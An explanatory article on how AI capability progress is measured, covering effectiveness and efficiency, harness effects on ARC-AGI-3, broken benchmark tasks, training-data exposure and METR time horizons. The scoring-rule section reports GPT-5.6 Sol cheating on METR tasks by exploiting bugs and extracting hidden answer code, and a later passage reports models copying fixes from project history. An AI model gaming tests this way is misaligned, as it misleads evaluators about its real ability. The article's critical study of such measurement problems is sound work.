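# Measuring progress in AI capability: effectiveness, efficiency and the Legg-Hutter intelligence score

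## What progress in AI capability means

Progress in AI capability means that artificial intelligence systems can do more over time and that it costs less to have them do it. Researchers track it through tests, prices and statistical indices. Their estimates of its speed differ, partly because "progress" covers both developments, and one can happen without the other.

One of these developments is a machine solving a problem that no machine had solved before. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from a public list of questions associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per conjecture to prove or disprove it without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%.

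The other development is getting a familiar result for less money. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, verified that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro scored only slightly higher than o3 but cost about 1/390 as much per puzzle.

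### Effectiveness and efficiency

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a report by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop once it reaches human level. It defines AI capability progress to include gains in effectiveness, "the ability of a system to autonomously perform previously unsolvable tasks", and gains in efficiency, "the capacity to achieve equivalent outcomes with fewer computational and economic resources". It treats economic and social progress as separate from capability progress, and does not cover how to measure social progress.

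The word "autonomously" matters when reading company announcements. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a new result on prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. If the proof holds, the bound is new to mathematics, but how far it counts as a gain in effectiveness depends on how much of the work people did, which is unclear from the word "helped".

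In practice, "previously unsolvable" means that no earlier AI system had solved the task, though people may have solved it long ago. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of problems with known solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem in the hardest section, Tier 4, that no model had solved before. Epoch's preliminary analysis, quoted in longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), was that the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The result still fits the definition, because a task went from unsolved to solved, but the new ability may have been as much in finding the right paper as in doing the mathematics.

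Computation and money are different resources, so efficiency in one can change without the other. A company can cut its price to match a rival's without changing the number of operations behind each answer, and Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent fall in AI prices partly to such competition. A higher list price can also hide a gain in efficiency. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and Willison noted that GPT-5.2 cost 1.4 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.1. Yet the Pro version of GPT-5.2 achieved the 390-fold saving on ARC-AGI-1. A model with more expensive tokens may need fewer of them, so efficiency depends on the cost of the finished result.

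Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical quantity, the Legg-Hutter score, to describe what both gains have in common. The score is the average performance of an agent (any system that chooses actions) over every task that a computer program could pose, with simpler tasks counting more. Nobody can compute it exactly, so it serves as a definition to reason with and never appears as a test result.

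Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposed the Legg-Hutter intelligence score in 2007. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) quotes the informal version of their idea: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *From AGI to ASI* treats progress as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score, or in expected performance over some other very broad set of tasks, without applying the score literally. The breadth is useful because a system that improved only on one family of puzzles would gain very little by this standard, however impressive its results.

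They add that two systems with similar scores may be good at quite different things. In a small example from OpenAI's own comparison, Astra scored 64.6% on the Terminal-Bench Science test, against 52.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both using tools.

### Benchmarks, compute and harnesses

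In August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Astra had solved ten long-open mathematical problems, with proofs in Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof. None of the ten had yet been peer reviewed. Even if all of them hold up, they don't establish Astra's success rate, which also depends on how many problems it failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom do not consider such demonstrations a systematic study, so they built a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model attempts the same 68 conjectures on the same budget, and a conjecture counts as solved only if the model settles it in Lean.

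As models improve, their scores on a benchmark approach the maximum until it can no longer distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation. ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, even though the models it tests still differ a great deal. In OpenAI's table, five recent models from two companies all score either 97.5% or 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, while the same five range from 21.4% to 64.6% on the newer Terminal-Bench Science.

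Benchmarks can saturate quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in March 2026, and Astra scored 97.6% in September, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because Astra's is for a second version of the problem set. Once a benchmark is saturated, it cannot show further gains in effectiveness, but it can still show gains in efficiency, because later systems can reach the same near-perfect score with fewer resources.

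An AI system requires computation at two stages. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model, and every task adds to it. A model can use more inference compute on a task by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by producing several answers and selecting one.

The more people use a model, the less its training adds to the cost of each task. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training and each task costs two cents to run. Over a billion tasks, training adds ten cents to each, for a total of twelve cents. Over ten billion tasks, it adds one cent, for a total of three cents. A tester who pays for access sees only the developer's price, which may not reflect the cost of training.

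Every test also involves a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools, stores its memory and controls whether it may try again. The harness can have a very large effect on the score. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in ARC Prize's series, places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments that it must learn to handle as it goes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different harness with two settings enabled. One setting retained the model's earlier reasoning, and the other enabled compaction, which condenses a long session so that work can continue.

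ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for the later model. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model select notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and used compaction. The model was the same in both cases, so a benchmark score describes a model and its harness together.

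### The performance-cost curve

A single test run yields a score and a cost. Most current systems can produce many such pairs because the user can set how long they reason. The performance-cost curve connects these pairs to show the best score a system reaches at each level of spending per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, with a line connecting each model's results at different reasoning levels. The lines typically flatten as reasoning time grows. Genewein and colleagues also observe that today's models in general plateau fairly soon as they use more inference compute.

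Let S(c) be the best score a system can reach when it may spend up to c dollars on each task. S never falls as c rises, because a system allowed to spend more can still spend less. Let C(s) be the smallest amount per task with which the system can reach the score s. The efficiency gain at that score is the old system's C(s) divided by the new system's. If the old system cannot reach s at any level of spending, it has no C(s), so there is no ratio, and a new system that reaches s has made a gain in effectiveness. Testers have limited budgets, so they cannot directly observe that a score was out of reach at any price, and researchers distinguish the two kinds of gain in several ways.

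A new system can raise the curve, shift it towards lower cost, or do both. Figures from the news site The Decoder show a nearly pure shift towards lower cost. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents per task, while the older o1-pro had needed roughly eleven dollars for comparable results. This made o4-mini some 220 times cheaper, though its score was far below the best available. The two Erdős conjectures are an example of raising the curve, because Astra, at $300 per problem, scored above zero on a set from which no human or machine had yet solved anything.

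Many new models improve both effectiveness and efficiency, and efficiency can be measured in time as well as dollars. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's simulations.

A single number can leave out much of what the curve shows. OpenAI's comparison table gives each model's highest score at any level of effort, which is the top of its curve, but not what that score cost or how the model would do on a tenth of the budget. A single efficiency figure is also limited. The 390-fold saving applies to scores of about 90% on ARC-AGI-1, and the ratio could be quite different at 50% or on another test. The 390-fold figure also depends on ARC Prize's estimate of what the o3 preview cost.

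### Who needs the distinction

Predicting when a task will be automated requires knowing about effectiveness, since lower costs don't help if every system fails at the task. Efficiency matters for predicting how widely or how cheaply machines will do it. The two predictions can differ greatly, as they did for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the foundation had already paid people roughly $5 per puzzle to solve such puzzles. In its most expensive setting, o3 cost $4,500 per puzzle, about 900 times as much. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro cost 390 times less than o3 but still more than twice as much as a person. An observer who looked only at scores would have dated the automation of these puzzles to December 2024, but an employer who wanted results at that level would still have hired people at the end of 2025.

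Efficiency can matter a lot even if effectiveness stops improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. If that rate held, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, roughly $15,000 in eight and a little under $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only the richest organisations can now afford to use would become ordinary purchases, even if the most advanced systems gained no new abilities. Genewein and colleagues call this Cognitive Industrialization, by analogy with mechanical industrialization, and expect some degree of it even if their estimates are wrong by orders of magnitude.

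They also give reasons why costs might fall more slowly. More advanced systems may need much more compute, and a large share of useful work may require those systems. Competition can also slow the decline. In computer security, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it. A defender who buys last year's capability at a hundredth of the price may still lose to an attacker who has this year's.

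## Fixing the system, the tasks and the scoring rule

The difference between an older result and a newer one measures progress in the models only if the testers kept everything else the same: the software around the model, the scoring rule, the tasks, the budget and the amount of human help. Changing any of these can move a score as much as a new generation of models does.

### The model and its harness

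In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses. All the runs used ARC Prize's unpublished "Semi-Private" games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
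| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Both harnesses use the same games, but the Standard harness lacks preserved reasoning and compaction, two memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Astra therefore retains less information in the Standard harness.

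In July, OpenAI had described how GPT-5.6 Sol performed without those features. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. After OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

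Astra's two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use "max" effort and 45 points when both use "high". The harness also mattered more than the effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with reasoning set to "max".

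The Standard harness is better for comparisons over time because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Scores in that harness rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% from a different harness, which added 37 points to the apparent improvement. The technology news site TNW also made that comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

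The Provider Adapter could also support a comparison over time if older models ran in it on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is the nearest available figure, but it comes from the public games, and ARC Prize accepts differences of up to 15 points between public and Semi-Private scores when it verifies outside submissions. Provider features also change, so a later rise in scores could come from a better adapter rather than a better model.

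OpenAI reasonably objects that the Standard harness withholds memory that the models were trained to use and that customers have in ChatGPT. The 99.9% score is therefore a better guide to what a customer could build with Astra. But a capable system doesn't always require a new model. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

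### The scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline and gives less credit to solutions that take more actions, so a player can finish every game and still score below 100%. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the environments, while OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who read Sol's 38.3% as the share of games it solved, and compared it with 100% for people, would greatly overestimate the gap.

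How evaluators treat cheating can matter even more. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, derived three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon from one set of software tasks. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

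METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the same attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The confidence interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

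The choice also changes Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about 600 days.

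Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate what a model can do, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The full title of METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

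### The tasks

Even with a fixed scoring rule, a benchmark can mislead if its tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which made it look as if progress in AI coding had slowed.

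OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three issues, but the description covers only one.

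The audit examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which o3 had found difficult, and judged 59.4% of them broken. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, though the audit did not examine the other 362. If nobody could solve the 82 broken problems as written, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so the slowdown may have occurred because few solvable problems were left.

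Exposure to the tasks during training distorts the trend in the opposite direction. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code, so the official fix may have been in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the details of the fix, including the line numbers.

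GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. These 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on this benchmark, about as much as the whole improvement over the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them depended on memory, but the comparison shows how a newer model could extend the trend by having seen more answers, without being any better at programming.

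OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

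Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. Some of the tests in SWE-Bench Pro reject correct work, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. At a pass rate of 80.3%, the model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. So at least 56 of the passes, and perhaps more than 100, came from broken tasks. The rise from 23.3% is too large for the flaws to explain fully, but 80.3% isn't a reliable measure of how many tasks the model could properly solve.

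A model can also look up an answer during the test. The coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Opus could apparently solve many of these tasks without looking up the fix, since the score would otherwise have fallen much further. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions this way.

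Keeping tasks private reduces both kinds of exposure. ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to retain no data from its Semi-Private games, and it disables web search by default. It still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. New tasks, however, break the continuity of the trend. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Old and new scores are comparable only if the testers run the old models on the new tasks, as METR did.

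### The budget

A score reported without its cost can't be placed on a performance-cost curve, and readers can't safely guess the cost from the score. Among Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, the highest-scoring run was also the cheapest. The run with reasoning set to "none" scored 35.2% and cost almost twice as much.

Five of the six Standard runs cost more and scored lower than the one that reached 62.7% for $26,098, so they fall below the curve and only one point on it is known. In the Provider Adapter harness, two points are known, 98.6% for $17,332 and 99.9% for $18,817. We can therefore tell very little from the twelve runs about what Astra could do for, say, $5,000.

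Spending limits can hide part of the curve too. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs exceeded that. Its leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as incorrect, so if the cap were strictly enforced, a model could score low because its run ran out of money. The foundation calculates costs from retail prices, so a price cut also moves a model's plotted points.

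Time and cost are especially useful for comparing models that both succeed. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, but it took longer and cost more, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The success rates show a gain in effectiveness after Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra mainly in time and cost.

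### Human help

Genewein and colleagues count a new ability as a gain in effectiveness only if the system exercises it autonomously. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone, so it doesn't show whether the system acted autonomously. A more direct test is to vary how much help the system gets and compare its scores.

ASI-Bench, a set of 60 scientific research tasks, does this with four levels of guidance, ranging from a prompt that explains the whole method to one that gives only the objective and the data. Unizen AI, a Swedish company, reports in a press release that the average score of the 18 AI systems in the benchmark's paper fell by 24 points between those two levels, to 26.6. About half of the average score at full guidance therefore depended on people explaining how to do the work.

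Unizen's own system scored just under 80 at every level, by the company's unofficial measurement. It uses no language model and never reads the guidance, so withdrawing the guidance had no effect on its score. It relies instead on mathematical models built for each task before the test, so its steady score doesn't make it more autonomous than the others.

A harness can contain the same kind of prior help. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness but 0% on an unfamiliar environment. ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who designed the harness.

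A practical test is whether the help would still work on a task the helper had never seen. Preserved reasoning and condensed sessions contain no information about any particular game, so by this test Astra's 99.9% is the system's own work, whereas the 97.1% is largely the work of the people who built the harness. Tools that a model writes for itself while being tested also count as its own work. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added separate programs for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers couldn't run code, so those results shouldn't be compared with the human baseline.

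### A record of the test conditions

Two results can be compared only if each has a record of the conditions that could have changed it. Here is such a record for Astra's two best-known runs.

| Condition | Standard run | Provider Adapter run |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, max | GPT-6 Astra, high |
| Harness | Carries forward notes the model chooses | Preserves reasoning and condenses long sessions |
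| Outside tools | No code execution or web search | No code execution or web search |
| Tasks | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private games | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private games |
| Scoring rule | Actions compared with a human baseline | Actions compared with a human baseline |
| Number of runs | One | One |
| Cost at retail prices | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Game-specific human help | None | None |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |

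If two records differ only in the model, a difference in score is evidence about the model. These two also differ in harness and reasoning effort, so the 37-point gap between them is not evidence of progress over time. For coding benchmarks, the record should also state whether the model could have seen the answers in training and how the testers handled cheating.

The number of runs determines how small a difference is worth interpreting. ARC Prize reports a single run, while METR makes six attempts at each task and gives a confidence interval. According to TNW, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. A developer that repeats a test under different conditions and publishes only the best result can make that variation look like progress, so the record should include every run.

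The record also needs a date, because published scores change. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that the company had altered five figures after publication. Sol's score on the security test ExploitBench had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell, and the company said it was looking into restoring the original.

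## Measuring effectiveness: counting what was unsolved before

Once testers have fixed the conditions, they can measure progress on previously unsolvable problems. Epoch AI keeps sets of very hard mathematics problems and counts how many each model solves. METR orders software tasks by how long people take to complete them, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

### Counting solved problems

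The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose quickly. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, but by then Epoch had corrected errors in the problem set and cut it to 43 problems. The early 5% may have been too low, because an error in a reference answer can make a correct solution count as wrong. But the corrections don't explain the whole rise, since the best score had already reached 38% in March, before Epoch changed the set.

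The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, unlike the Tier 4 problems, had no known answers when Epoch assembled the set. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the public list of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open problems. Each had to be one whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

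The design responds to objections the mathematician Terence Tao raised in a 2026 lecture. As Adamczewski and Bloom summarise them, companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. It is also unclear how much mathematicians guided the models, or how much of each solution was already in the literature. In FrontierMath Erdős, every model gets one attempt at each problem, within 72 hours of working time and the $300 budget. The models have no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

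Under these rules, Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. With so few successes, the standard error on Astra's 3% is about two percentage points, so the score alone is weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. However, Epoch tried Astra on the same two problems several more times, and it succeeded in all ten attempts, including the original two, so the original successes were evidently not luck.

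### Attempts and spending

The extra attempts also covered other problems. Epoch varied the software around the model and allowed larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the results for all five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
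| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch still gives Astra's score as two because these attempts didn't follow the benchmark's rules. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so the average cost per solved problem rose from roughly $10,000 to $44,000.

A pricing error shows how much the official score depends on the budget. Epoch tested Astra before OpenAI had published its prices, so the testing software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's were about twice as high, so attempts stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. During this run Astra also disproved problem 1, a conjecture from 1931, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score because it cost more than $300, but with a $500 limit Astra would have scored three.

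The number of attempts matters in a similar way. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Astra solved problem 548 once in three attempts. If p is one third, a single attempt will usually fail, but five will produce a solution about 87% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if p is zero. Astra completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 other problems, 172 attempts in all, and solved none.

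One success in several attempts should count as an ability only if someone can recognise the success. A mathematician with five attempted proofs can use Lean to discard the four that fail. A company that asks for five business plans has no such checker and may not be able to tell which one is good. A count of problems solved in at least one attempt is therefore a better measure of ability in mathematics and programming than in work that is hard to check.

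A problem may also be unsolved by AI only because nobody has asked a model to solve it. One of the ten results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August concerned nonsofic groups, algebraic objects whose existence had been an open question. The blogger Zvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that Sol and Claude Fable have since also proved that these groups exist, in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, at least one of the ten results didn't require a new model. A model may have been able to solve a problem before the date of the first solution, and testers can only discover this by running older models on the same problem.

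By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page lists these solutions separately from the official scores. Future models may have seen the proofs in training, so Epoch can exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained after October, that would leave at most 51 problems. These would probably be the hardest, so a better model could solve a lower percentage of them than Astra did of the full set.

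### How METR calculates a time horizon

A count of solved problems doesn't show how much harder one problem is than another. METR uses how long a task takes people as a common scale for difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is based on this scale.

METR first times hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

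The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the relationship between the logarithm of the task's length and the model's chance of success. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Finding the 80% horizon means solving the same equation for P(t) = 0.8.

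A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very different. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, on its older task suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a shallow slope, with b about 0.58. On the same curve, Opus 4.5 would complete about a third of 16-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

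The threshold can also change how much progress there seems to have been. On the older suite, the 50% horizon rose from 173 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 289 for Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon stayed at around half an hour. The 50% horizon is relevant to someone who wants a first draft to check, but someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised would care more about the 80% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over longer periods.

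A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks the length of its 50% horizon. METR examined how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only about a third of the tasks, much as it helped with only some of the Erdős problems.

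### The series and its revisions

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The table gives some of its estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
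| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. On the new suite, the estimate is 131 days for the period since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for the period since 2024. For the whole period since 2019 it is about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. A doubling time of 196 days would multiply the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days would multiply it by about 17.

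On 3 March, METR corrected an error in its regularization, a statistical technique that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR, as quoted in PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations*. The January table predates the correction, and a 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256. That is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the 89-day rate, so the correction matters more for ranking individual models than for the overall trend.

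Forecasters sometimes convert time horizons into the share of tasks that AI can automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this for AI research. The conversion requires an additional assumption about how many tasks there are of each length.

### Estimates above 16 hours

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. METR is now running out of tasks that the best models usually fail. The journalist Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

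If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. A few extra successes or failures can then move the estimate by many hours. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them; the other lengths were estimates. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it put Claude Mythos Preview on the chart on 8 May.

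Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January, METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues extends the suite again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks are more open-ended and would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

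### What human time leaves out

The weakness on judgment is a problem for any scale based on human time alone, because tasks that take a person equally long can differ in difficulty for a model. Fixing a program until it passes a test and deciding which experiment to run next can each take a person two hours, but AI developers find it much easier to train models on the first, because software can check the result. A model's success rate on two-hour tasks therefore depends on which ones METR chose.

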